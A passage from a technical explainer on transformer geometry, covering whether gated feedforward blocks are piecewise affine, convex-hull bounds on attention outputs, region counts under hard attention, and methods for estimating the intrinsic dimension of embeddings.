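and the average is $\sigma(a)\cdot a + (1 - \sigma(a))\cdot 0 = a\,\sigma(a)$, which is exactly SiLU. The weight is also a probability in a simple statistical model, in which every input is one of two centres plus Gaussian noise. It is then the probability that the input came from the "on" centre. With $a = 2$, the unit is on with probability 0.88 and outputs 1.76, where a ReLU would output 2.

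Balestriero and Baraniuk add a parameter $\beta$ that controls how soft or hard the region assignment is, by changing the weight to $\sigma\bigl(\tfrac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,a\bigr)$. At $\beta = \tfrac12$ the unit is SiLU. As $\beta$ approaches 1 it becomes ReLU, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes the straight line $a/2$. They also point out that a hard region assignment, unlike the soft weight, contains no information about confidence, which depends on the distance to the boundary.

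This is a correct and useful account of one smooth unit, but it doesn't make the unit piecewise affine. The formula in the 2024 paper multiplies each region's affine map by 1 if the token is in that region and by 0 otherwise. The soft version replaces these ones and zeros with probabilities that change whenever the token moves. The output is then a weighted average of many affine maps, so no part of SiLU's graph is straight.

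The soft reading also makes it much less meaningful to say that a token has a region for a whole layer. Suppose a block has 10,000 units, each with a 99% probability of being in its more likely state. If the units are independent, the most likely activation pattern has a probability of $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the units' probabilities multiply in this way if their weight rows are orthogonal. Blocks in language models usually have more units than input coordinates, so their rows can't all be orthogonal, and this calculation is an idealisation.

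The description is still defensible as an approximation for a block with a single smooth branch. SiLU and ReLU differ by $|a|/(1 + e^{|a|})$, which peaks at about 0.28 when $|a|$ is near 1.3, then falls to 0.03 at $|a| = 5$ and below 0.001 at $|a| = 10$. So far from all the boundaries, the smooth block behaves almost like a ReLU block.

### The missing branch

SwiGLU has a second branch, which the 2018 argument doesn't cover. Applying the same averaging to a gated unit gives $\sigma(g)\cdot gu + (1 - \sigma(g))\cdot 0$, so SwiGLU is the soft version of ReGLU. But the "on" piece is the product $gu$, which isn't affine, and replacing $\sigma(g)$ with a hard 0-or-1 switch doesn't change that.

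Some of the trouble may come from using the name "sigmoid gated linear unit" for two different activations. Balestriero and Baraniuk use it for $a\,\sigma(a)$, which has one branch. The 2024 paper uses it for the activation in Llama-type models, where a second matrix supplies another factor.

A counterexample with two units and a single input $x$ settles the matter. Let the first unit have gate $x$ and value $x$, and the second have gate $-x$ and value $-x$. With ReGLU, the sum of their outputs is

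$$\max(0, x)\,x + \max(0, -x)\,(-x).$$

For positive $x$ the first term is $x^2$ and the second is zero. For negative $x$ the first is zero and the second is $(-x)(-x) = x^2$. At $x = 0$ both are zero. The sum is therefore $x^2$ everywhere.

With SwiGLU, the sum is

$$x^2\sigma(x) + (-x)^2\sigma(-x) = x^2\,\bigl[\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)\bigr] = x^2,$$

because $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$. A straight line meets a parabola in at most two points, so a function made of $N$ affine pieces can agree with $x^2$ at no more than $2N$ inputs. No finite number of pieces is enough.

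Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance*, state both identities as a lemma. They wanted to show that a transformer can compute squared distances between atoms, and they think the exact quadratic may be an advantage of gated units. The lemma is correct, but their proof for ReGLU has a sign error because it uses the intermediate expression $|x|x$, which is negative for negative $x$.

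One might object that these weights are contrived. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, derive a more general identity that answers this. Reversing the sign of the input reverses every gate and every value, and SiLU satisfies $\phi(g) - \phi(-g) = g$. So for any SwiGLU block without biases,

$$f(\mathbf{x}) + f(-\mathbf{x}) = V\,\bigl[W\mathbf{x} \odot P\mathbf{x}\bigr].$$

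ReLU and GELU satisfy the same condition, so the identity also covers ReGLU and GEGLU. If $f$ consisted of finitely many affine pieces, the left-hand side would too. But the right-hand side is purely quadratic, so along any line through the origin it is either a parabola or zero. The piecewise affine formula could therefore hold only if the right-hand side were zero for every input, and there is no reason to expect this of trained weights. Restricting the inputs to vectors of one length, as plain RMSNorm does, barely helps, because the right-hand side would still have to be constant over all of them.

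### Two sources of curvature

Shi and Fu also write out the second derivatives of a gated block. One unit contributes its output weight times the matrix

$$\phi''(g)\,u\,\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top + \phi'(g)\,\bigl(\mathbf{w}\mathbf{p}^\top + \mathbf{p}\mathbf{w}^\top\bigr).$$

An affine map would have zero second derivatives. In a gated unit, the term with $\phi''$ comes from the smoothness of the switch, and for SiLU it shrinks rapidly as the gate moves away from zero in either direction. The term with $\phi'$ comes from multiplying the two branches, and $\phi'$ is close to 1 when the gate is strongly positive. For ReGLU inside a region, the $\phi''$ term is exactly zero, but the product term remains in full for every unit that is on.

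Being far from a boundary therefore justifies replacing SwiGLU with ReGLU, but not calling a SwiGLU block nearly affine. Even the replacement has an error in each unit equal to the SiLU error multiplied by $|u|$, and $|u|$ has no fixed upper limit.

The effect of the remaining curvature depends on the size of the region. On the interval from 0 to 1, the best straight line for $x^2$ is $x - \tfrac18$, which is off by at most 0.125. Four equal pieces would bring the error below 0.01, but the two gates in the counterexample both switch at zero, so they provide only one region for the whole interval. Enough affine pieces can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, but the gates are not guaranteed to put the boundaries where they would make the approximation accurate.

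### What a region means in a gated block

The signs of the gates still divide the input space into regions with flat sides. As in a ReLU block, these regions form a power diagram, and without biases they are cones. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026), whose title takes up Shazeer's remark, describes gated layers this way. With ReLU gates the partition is the same as for an ordinary ReLU layer, but the function on each cell is quadratic. If $S$ is the set of units with positive gates and $\mathbf{v}_k$ the column of $V$ for unit $k$, a ReGLU block computes

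$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k \in S} \mathbf{v}_k\,(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{p}_k\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

throughout the region. The activation pattern still selects one formula exactly, and deleting the units that are off still works. What remains just doesn't multiply out into a single matrix.

In a SwiGLU block, one smooth formula applies to every input, so the pattern of on and off units doesn't select a formula. A unit's boundary marks the inputs where its gate, and hence its output, passes through zero. A unit with a negative gate is labelled "off" for convenience, but it still contributes to the block's output. With a gate of −1, for example, it passes on −0.27 times its value, as the third row of the earlier table shows.

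Gate signs also don't show the direction of a unit's contribution. An active ReLU unit always adds a positive multiple of its output column, but a gated unit can also add a negative one, so it can push two tokens in the same gate region in opposite directions. In the example unit, the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, −2) have the same gate, but the outputs are 3 and −3.

Work on faster inference provides evidence that the gate alone is an incomplete summary. Liu and colleagues ranked units by the size of the full product and dropped the smallest 70%, which raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. Existing methods that rank units by only one branch lost considerably more quality at high sparsity, which *Prox* attributes to the missing factor. These rankings use magnitudes, whereas a region records only signs and so contains even less information.

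This weakens one of the 2024 paper's theoretical claims. Balestriero and colleagues measure the expressivity of a feedforward block by the number of regions the attention output can reach. For a ReLU block, that number is closely tied to how many different affine maps are available, but for SwiGLU it counts sign patterns of the gate. Shazeer's bilinear block has no regions to count, yet it performed almost as well as ReGLU, so the number of regions is a doubtful measure of what a gated block can do.

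The regions may still be useful for describing texts. Gate signs and distances to gate boundaries are well defined, and a classifier that uses them can work whether or not the block is affine between the boundaries. Whether it does work has to be checked on test data.

### Deciding what to call the description

Whether the description is exact for a given model depends mostly on how many matrices feed the units and which activation function the block uses, both of which are specified in the code.

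| Feedforward block | Within one region | Appropriate description |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or leaky ReLU, one branch | affine | exact |
| SiLU or GELU, one branch | smooth, nearly affine far from boundaries | approximate |
| Squared ReLU, one branch | quadratic | exact regions, but not affine maps |
| ReGLU | quadratic | exact regions, but not affine maps |
| SwiGLU or GEGLU | smooth, with the same formula in every region | a definition of possibly useful regions |
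| Bilinear | no switch, so no regions | not applicable |

Squared ReLU is easy to misclassify because it has a single projection into the units but computes the same function as a ReGLU unit with identical rows in both branches. Two squared ReLU units can therefore also produce $x^2$. *ParGLU* (2026) lists squared ReLU as the non-gated alternative to SwiGLU.

The following checks then settle most cases.

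1. **Count the branches.** The name of the activation isn't enough, because Shazeer tested Swish both with and without a second branch. Models that someone has converted to ReLU to save computation need the same check. Replacing only the switch in a SwiGLU block produces ReGLU.
2. **Test the block for affinity.** Choose two inputs with the same gate signs and compare the output at their midpoint with the average of their outputs. Regions are convex, so the midpoint has the same signs, and in an affine region the two results agree up to rounding. The ReGLU unit in the example gives 3 at (2, 1) and 15 at (4, 1), an average of 9, but it gives 8 at the midpoint (3, 1).
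3. **Measure the error where real tokens lie.** Start from normalised vectors taken from actual texts, and take steps that come close to the region's boundary. Any smooth function looks affine over a short enough step, so a tiny step proves nothing.
4. **Compare the description with its use.** Counting gate patterns or measuring distances to gate boundaries requires only the regions. Applying one matrix to every input in a region requires an exact affine map, or a measured error small enough to ignore. Freezing the gates at one token does give a linear map, but in general it reproduces the block's output only at that token.

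## Bounding where an attention layer's output can lie

A feedforward block receives its input from attention, so the regions a token can fall in depend on where the attention output can lie. Balestriero and colleagues give two results that bound this output, one for a single head and one for the whole attention block. Both follow from the arithmetic of weighted averages. They also hold exactly for Llama-type models, because they don't involve the gated feedforward block.

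### From attention weights to a sum of hulls

When one head updates token $i$, it computes

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_j\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \cdots + e^{s_i}},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $s_j$ its score. Since these weights are positive and add up to 1, the output lies in the convex hull of the values, wherever the scores come from. Llama's positional encoding, for example, rotates queries and keys but leaves the values alone, so it can move the output within the hull but never outside it.

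Each head then applies its output matrix. Because this map is linear, it turns a weighted average of the values into the same weighted average of the mapped values, so the result lies in the hull of the mapped values. The block adds the heads' results, so its output lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls, which is the set of all sums of one point from each hull.

Take "Nobody likes you" again, with two heads and vectors of two coordinates. After the output matrices, let the values in head 1 be (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), as in the background section, and those in head 2 be (2, 2), (0, 2) and (2, 0). Each head has a triangle. If both heads put all their weight on one token each, there are nine possible sums:

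| | Head 2 on "Nobody" | Head 2 on "likes" | Head 2 on "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 1 on "Nobody"** | (6, 2) | (4, 2) | (6, 0) |
| **Head 1 on "likes"** | (2, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |
| **Head 1 on "you"** | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

Six of these points are the corners of a hexagon (filled circles), and the other three lie inside it:

```
 6  ●       ●
 5
 4          ○
 3
 2  ●       ○       ○       ●
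 1
 0          ●               ●
    0   1   2   3   4   5   6
```

With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, head 1 outputs (2, 0.8). If head 2 has weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, it outputs (0.8, 1.4), and the block's output is (2.8, 2.2), well inside the hexagon. The hexagon is this large because the heads can have different weights. If both heads always used the same weights, the output would stay in the triangle with corners (6, 2), (0, 6) and (2, 0), which has a little over half the hexagon's area.

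The residual addition then shifts the hexagon by the token's own vector without changing its shape. In this plane, normalisation would project the hexagon onto a circle, which has one fewer dimension. In a larger space, plain RMSNorm removes a dimension only if the flat subspace containing the shifted hull passes through the origin.

### Testing the dimension bound

Balestriero and colleagues also bound the dimension of the set in which the output lies. They count the attention weights above zero in each head and add up the counts:

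$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \#\{\,j \le i : a_{hj} > 0\,\}.$$

The bound is correct but less informative than it appears. Apart from rounding error, softmax gives a nonzero weight to every token that the causal mask lets through. Every such token therefore counts in every head, and the sum is just the number of these tokens times the number of heads. For the hexagon, the sum is six, although the figure is two-dimensional.

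Part of the gap comes from counting corners as dimensions. Three points span at most a plane, and $n$ points span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. The rest comes from the widths of the matrices. A head that works with values of $d_v$ coordinates can't produce a hull of more than $d_v$ dimensions, and no set of output vectors can have more dimensions than the $d$ coordinates of the model's vectors. Together these give

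$$\dim \le \min\bigl(d,\ H\cdot\min(i - 1,\ d_v)\bigr).$$

Llama 2 7B has 32 heads of width 128 and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, which gives:

| Tokens read | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 | 96 | 64 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 3,168 |
| 129 | 4,128 | 4,096 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 4,096 |

From the 129th token on, the theorem places no restriction on the dimension. The hull still limits how far the output can go in each direction, but it may well extend in every direction. It may also be very thin in most of them, and a direction in which the hull is a thousandth of a unit wide counts the same toward the dimension as any other.

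The bound depends on how many attention weights are positive, not on their size, so a weight of 0.000001 counts as much as a weight of 0.9. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues that a prompt whose tokens attend strongly to one another raises the dimension and makes the next token's computation more expressive. Their experiments instead count the weights above a cut-off. Because this count leaves out small positive weights, it is no longer an upper bound on the dimension.

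### One text gives one point

For a given text, the model computes one set of weights and one output, such as (2.8, 2.2), which is a single point and so has dimension zero. The hexagon shows the outputs that other weights could have produced from the same values, though there may be no text that produces those weights. Changing a word usually changes both the values and the weights, so the hull changes along with the output point inside it.

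The hull bounds the output for a single text, so it is different from a data manifold, the surface on which the outputs for many real texts lie. A thousand comments give a thousand hulls, each containing one output. Those outputs could lie along a curve even if every hull had 4,096 dimensions, or they could spread out in many directions even if every comment had only two words and every hull was small. Finding out how many dimensions real texts occupy requires collecting their outputs and measuring them.

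Even for one fixed set of values, the layer's output may not be able to reach every part of the hull. All the heads compute their queries from the same token vector, so their weights can't vary independently when that vector changes. The Minkowski sum treats the weights as independent, so it is an outer bound.

### How many regions the output can reach

The proposition of Balestriero and colleagues mentioned in the feedforward section states that the number of reachable regions grows exponentially with the dimension of the attention output. It follows from the region-counting formula when the dimension of the hull replaces the full input dimension. For 100 units with boundaries in general position, a line can cross at most 101 regions, a plane 5,051, a three-dimensional flat space 166,751 and a four-dimensional one about 4.1 million. Growth slows as the dimension approaches the number of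 units, and the count can never exceed $2^{100}$.

These upper limits apply to whole lines and planes, but a hull is bounded, so many boundaries may miss it. Suppose the hexagon went straight into the toy layer from the feedforward section, ignoring the residual addition and normalisation. That layer's boundaries are the lines $x = y$ and $x + y = 1$, which divide the plane into four regions, the most the proposition allows. Everywhere in the hexagon $x + y$ is at least 2, so unit 2 is always on and the hexagon overlaps only two of the four regions. The text's actual output, (2.8, 2.2), lies in the region where both units are on.

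### From a region count to reasoning

Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this proposition to argue that adding heads or lengthening the prompt raises the dimension, which allows more regions and therefore a closer approximation of a complicated function. They suggest that this may be why language models reason better when they are larger or when the prompt contains worked examples.

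The first test of the idea used a sine curve and a model with one attention block and one feedforward block. With more heads or a longer context, the feedforward block divided the input into more regions and the fit improved. This shows that the mechanism can work, but neither comparison isolates its effect. Adding heads also adds parameters, and the frequency of the model's position signal depended on the context length, so a longer context also changed the input.

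The experiments on real models used about 300 questions from GSM8K-Zero that Llama 3 Instruct models had answered wrongly. Each question was preceded by one to ten worked examples, and another model, Mixtral 8×22B, judged the new answers. The more the examples increased the number of last-layer attention weights above a threshold, the more often the new answer was correct. Random tokens or scrambled examples increased this number much less, and sometimes lowered it. When given these instead of worked examples, the 8B model gave correct answers about 40% of the time.

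The 40% figure deserves attention because the model had initially answered every question wrongly, so the experiment could detect improvements but not losses. Many answers improved even when the added text was meaningless. Worked examples also show the model what kind of answer to give, so they could raise both the count and the accuracy without either causing the other.

The proposition also can't explain why layers differ, because it treats them all alike. Adding tokens of any kind raised the count in the first layer, but only the count in the last layers was reliably related to correct answers. The strict bound can't explain why a tenth example should help, either. Llama 3 8B has the same head count and widths as Llama 2 7B, so its bound also stops rising at 129 tokens, and a prompt with several worked examples is usually longer than that.

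Cosentino and Shekkizhar acknowledge that being able to approximate a function is not the same as generalising, and that their experiments are limited. Balestriero and colleagues call the number of available regions "necessary but not sufficient" for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Even "necessary" seems too strong without some estimate of how many regions a task needs, because a limit far above that number would not constrain the model.

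### When attention is itself piecewise affine

When an attention head can attend to only one token, softmax gives that token a weight of 1. The head then outputs the token's value, which is a linear function of its normalised vector. This is always the case for the first token of a text under a causal mask. If the feedforward block uses ReLU and we ignore normalisation, the whole layer is piecewise affine for that token. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) start from this case in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They describe an isolated token's path through the layers as a piecewise linear flow, and treat attention to other tokens as a separate mechanism that shifts the token from one such flow to another.

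The piecewise affine description fails once there is a second token. If the two tokens have values 1 and 0, and the first token's score minus the second's is $s$, the output is the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which has no straight section.

Straight boundaries return if one replaces softmax with a hard maximum, so that the token with the highest score gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, hold the keys fixed, let the query $\mathbf{q}$ vary, and show that the keys then divide the space of queries into a power diagram. The algebra is the same as for feedforward regions, with the offsets set to zero. The centres of the diagram are the keys themselves, and each key's head start is its squared length, so the key $\mathbf{k}$ with the largest dot product is the one for which $\lVert\mathbf{q} - \mathbf{k}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert^2$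 is smallest. For the query (1, 0) and three keys:

| Key | Dot product | Squared distance | Squared length of key | Distance minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The query coincides with the third key, but its dot product with the first key is the largest because the first key is longer. If all keys have the same length, the nearest key always has the largest dot product. Some keys may never have the largest dot product with any query. For example, a fourth key at (1, 0.5) would be a weighted average of the other three, so its dot product with any query would be the same weighted average of theirs and could not exceed all of them.

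Within a cell of this diagram, the output is the winning token's value and doesn't change as the query moves. At a boundary it jumps, for instance from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Hard attention with fixed keys and values is therefore piecewise constant, which is a special case of piecewise affine, but it is not continuous.

The boundaries are flat only because the keys are fixed. When the whole text varies, queries and keys change together, so each score is a product of two varying quantities. Su and Liu point out that the boundaries in the space of whole texts are then generally quadratic. Fixing the keys is still fairly realistic under a causal mask, where changing the last token leaves the keys of all earlier tokens unchanged in every layer. Only the last token's own key and value change.

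### How close softmax comes to the hard version

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the token with the largest weight is the same as under hard attention and the diagram's boundaries still mark where it changes. The outputs can differ a great deal. If the winning score leads every other score by at least $\delta$, Su and Liu prove that the softmax output differs from the winner's value by at most

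$$D\,(N - 1)\,e^{-\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $D$ the largest distance from the winner's value to any other value, and the scores already include the usual scaling.

For three tokens, a lead of 5.3 guarantees an error below 1% of $D$. For 1,000 tokens, the required lead is 11.5, and below 6.9 the formula is uninformative because its bound exceeds $D$, which the error can't exceed. In the running example, head 1 has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.51. Hard attention would output (4, 0), while softmax gives (2, 0.8). Hard attention approximates a head reasonably well when the head concentrates on a single token, but poorly when it averages over many. Su and Liu state that softmax attention is generally not affine on any open set.

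### Region counts for hard attention

With several heads, each head has its own power diagram, and overlaying them gives a combined diagram. Each of its cells is a set of queries for which no head changes the token it selects. $H$ heads and $N$ tokens allow $N^H$ combinations of selected tokens, but many never occur.

The hexagon shows which combinations can be selected. Suppose its two triangles were hulls of keys instead of values, both expressed in the space of the token's vector. Each head would divide the plane into three sectors around the origin, and overlaying them would give six, one for each corner of the hexagon. The three sums inside the hexagon are combinations that no vector selects, such as head 1 selecting "Nobody" while head 2 selects "likes". So the Minkowski sum of the value hulls limits the output, and the Minkowski sum of the key hulls has one corner for each combination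 that can be selected.

In general, Su and Liu bound the number of corners by a multiple of $N^H$ if there are fewer heads than the $d$ coordinates of the model's vectors, and by a multiple of $(HN)^{d-1}$ otherwise. For $L$ layers, they find that the largest possible number of affine regions grows with text length as

$$N^{\min(H,\ d-1)\,L}.$$

They prove this rate by deriving an upper bound and constructing weights that attain it. With two heads, two layers and vectors of at least three coordinates, the exponent is 4, so doubling the text length multiplies the maximum by about 16.

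The result applies to a heavily modified transformer. One token's vector varies while the context keys stay fixed, attention is hard, the feedforward blocks use ReLU, and there is no normalisation. The general model also replaces ordinary attention with an auxiliary version. Its values grow exponentially as softmax approaches the hard maximum, and its output is read on a logarithmic scale. This version has a continuous piecewise affine limit, which ordinary values would not give. The upper bound further assumes that no earlier layer flattens a region onto a later boundary. Most importantly, the formula describes the best possible choice of weights. Su and Liu leave the effects of training open, and Hanin and Rolnick found that trained ReLU networks fell far short of their theoretical maximum.

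Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, ask which piecewise affine functions a transformer can imitate. Each unit of a maxout network returns the largest of several affine functions, as do the max-affine splines in the feedforward section. Hard attention can compute this maximum if each token's value equals its score. With scores of 1, 4 and 2, the weights are 0, 1 and 0 and the output is 4. The output no longer jumps at a boundary, because two tokens with equal scores also have equal values. With softmax, the output is 3.65, or 3.9999 if the scores are first multiplied by 5.

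From this, Gu and colleagues construct three transformer blocks that exactly reproduce a maxout layer on any bounded, closed set of inputs, provided each unit compares no more functions than there are tokens. With softmax the match is approximate, and the scores must be scaled by a factor proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. The known region counts for deep maxout networks also apply to stacks of these blocks, so the number of regions a transformer can imitate grows exponentially with its depth.

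The whole text may vary here, so the setting is more general than Su and Liu's, but the architecture is far from practical. It needs an auxiliary token added to the text, and its size depends on the text length. For 100 tokens, each with one input number and one output number, the theorem's architecture has 10,100 heads of width 2 and vectors of 10,303 coordinates. Six such blocks can imitate a function with more than $10^{115}$ regions, and every three further blocks multiply the guaranteed number of regions by about $10^{115}$.

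This theorem also uses "regions" more loosely. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are not piecewise linear, and they count the regions of any piecewise linear function that an architecture can approximate arbitrarily closely as the architecture's own. One can't look for these regions in a trained model, since they belong to the approximated function.

Neither count helps much with explaining a text classifier, because both concern what some choice of weights could do, not what a given detector does with a given comment. Ma and Wolfinger make a similar point about Su and Liu's work, arguing that counting regions measures expressivity but doesn't by itself make a model interpretable. They propose identifying the region a token is in and following it from layer to layer.

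## Measuring the intrinsic dimension of embeddings

Researchers have to measure how many dimensions the vectors of real texts fill, because the hull bound doesn't determine that number. They call at least four different measurements "intrinsic dimension", and the results differ by orders of magnitude.

| Quantity | Computed from | Values in the studies below |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded attention count | the attention weights of one token in one layer | about 140 for a short text |
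| Nearest-neighbour dimension | distances between many vectors | mostly 5 to 35 |
| Number of principal components | variance of many vectors along straight directions | 235 to 501 |
| Trainable-parameter dimension | repeated training runs on one task | 200 to 5 billion |

Of the four, only the nearest-neighbour dimension estimates intrinsic dimension as the background section defined it.

### Counting attention weights

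Balestriero and colleagues compute the attention count for one token, usually the last, from the weights it gives to the tokens it can read. In each head, they find the largest weight, set the cut-off at a tenth of it, and count the tokens above the cut-off. Summed over heads, the count for token $i$ is

$$C(i) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \#\{\,j \le i : a_{hj} > 0.1\,\max_m a_{hm}\,\}.$$

They chose a tenth because the distribution of weights, each divided by the largest in its head, bends sharply near that value. Their printed formula omits the sum over heads, but the reported counts make sense only with it. The average over 280 short texts was 140, more than the usual number of tokens in such a text.

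For a text of 22 tokens and a model with 32 heads, the upper limit is 22 × 32 = 704. A score of 68 would mean the average head has just over two tokens above its cut-off.

The count mainly reflects how evenly the heads spread their attention. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.9, the other weights sum to 0.1 and at most one of them can exceed the cut-off of 0.09, so at most two tokens count. If the largest weight is 0.5, up to ten tokens can count. A head that gives every token the same weight reaches the maximum, even though its weights don't depend on what the tokens mean. Two tokens with identical values also count twice, although they add only one corner to the hull.

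Balestriero and colleagues reported that safety-trained models gave toxic output more often when the attention count was higher, but the texts also differed in content, so the higher count may not have caused the toxicity.

### Estimating dimension from neighbour distances

Nearest-neighbour methods start with a set of vectors, for example one from each of 10,000 texts. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco et al., 2018) introduced the two-neighbour estimator, TwoNN. For each vector, TwoNN computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

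The ratio carries information about dimension because the volume of a ball in $m$ dimensions grows as the $m$-th power of its radius. Suppose the points near a vector are evenly spread and its second neighbour is at distance $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$, so the probability that it lies within $r_2/t$ is $t^{-m}$. Therefore

$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-m},$$

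which matches the distribution given in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). On a curve, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one point in a thousand does. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

The value of $m$ that makes the observed ratios most likely is

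$$\hat m = \frac{N}{\ln\mu_1 + \cdots + \ln\mu_N}.$$

The ratios 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 have logarithms 0.18, 0.41 and 0.69, which add up to 1.28, so the estimate is 3 / 1.28 = 2.3. Averaging the three separate estimates of 5.5, 2.5 and 1.4 would give 3.1 instead, so one should average the logarithms before inverting. Three ratios are far too few, because the relative sampling error is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 58% here and 1% with 10,000 independent points.

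A related estimator uses $k$ neighbours instead of two. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{N(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_{i,k}}{r_{i,j}}\right]^{-1},$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its $j$-th neighbour. With $k = 2$ this is the formula above. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, developed another extension, Gride, which can compare more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. It is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN and shows how the estimate changes with distance.

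### Principal components and trainable parameters

Principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which a cloud of vectors varies most. After subtracting the mean vector, one computes the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ along these directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The dimension is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_q}{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_d} \ge 0.95.$$

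If four principal components have variances of 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first explains 60% of the total variance, the first two explain 90%, and the first three explain 98%. Three components are therefore enough to pass the 95% threshold, which is a convention.

Principal component analysis can't detect that a set is curved. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, but it needs two principal components because no straight line contains it. A component count far above the nearest-neighbour estimate may therefore indicate that the embeddings lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface, although the nearest-neighbour estimate might also be too low.

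The trainable-parameter dimension doesn't involve a cloud of vectors at all. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers must change for a pretrained model to learn a task. One writes the model's weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\mathbf{z}),$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the pretrained weights, $\mathbf{z}$ is a short list of trainable numbers and $P$ is a fixed projection that spreads them over the whole model. The dimension is the smallest length of $\mathbf{z}$ that reaches a chosen level of performance. With 200 trainable numbers, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached 90% of its full performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. This value describes a model and a task together, so it can't serve as a feature of an individual comment.

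### Choices that change the result

The attention count depends on its cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, nearly every token counts and the score just tracks text length. If it is close to the largest weight, only about one token per head counts and all texts get nearly the same score. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.2 times the largest weight, since a finding that depends on the cut-off is not reliable.

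Neighbour estimates require a similar choice, the scale of the neighbourhood. At very small scales, the coiled wire in the background section is three-dimensional because it has thickness. At somewhat larger scales it is one-dimensional, and the estimate rises again once the neighbourhood includes adjacent turns of the coil. Noise acts like the wire's thickness and usually makes TwoNN overestimate the dimension.

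Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated the dimension at several scales by repeating the estimate on random subsets of the data. Neighbouring points are further apart in a smaller subset, so the estimate reflects a larger scale. Their estimates changed least when they kept between half and an eighth of the data, and they reported the result for a quarter. If the estimates have no such stable range, there is no single dimension to report.

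The sample must also be large enough for the dimension being measured. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) uses simulations with known dimensions to show that neighbour estimators underestimate the dimension more as it rises. To test for this, one can generate artificial points of known dimension, with the same sample size and vector length as the real data, and check whether the estimator recovers that dimension. With principal components, a result near $N - 1$ suggests the sample is too small, because $N$ vectors can't have more than $N - 1$ directions of variance.

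Each layer produces a vector for every token, so one has to choose how to represent the text as a single vector. In a model with a causal mask, only the last token's vector depends on the whole text. If every text begins with the same start marker, the first token's vector is the same for all of them, so the distance $r_1$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Duplicate texts cause the same problem. Another option is to average over all tokens, but this may lower the estimate. Valeriani and colleagues saw this in an image network, although the estimate still followed the same pattern across layers.

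### How the estimates change with depth

Valeriani and colleagues applied TwoNN to each layer of transformers that model proteins or images as sequences. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 within the first third of the layers. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for many layers, and rose again near the output. The image models also peaked early, at 25 to 32, and the two larger ones had a second, lower peak towards the end.

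They then checked whether each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. For distantly related proteins, the share of neighbours that did was about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the image models, neighbours also matched most often in layers near a minimum of the dimension. In a preliminary test of Llama 2 70B on film-review sentences, the dimension had a more complicated profile with three peaks, but neighbours again agreed in sentiment most often at the first minimum.

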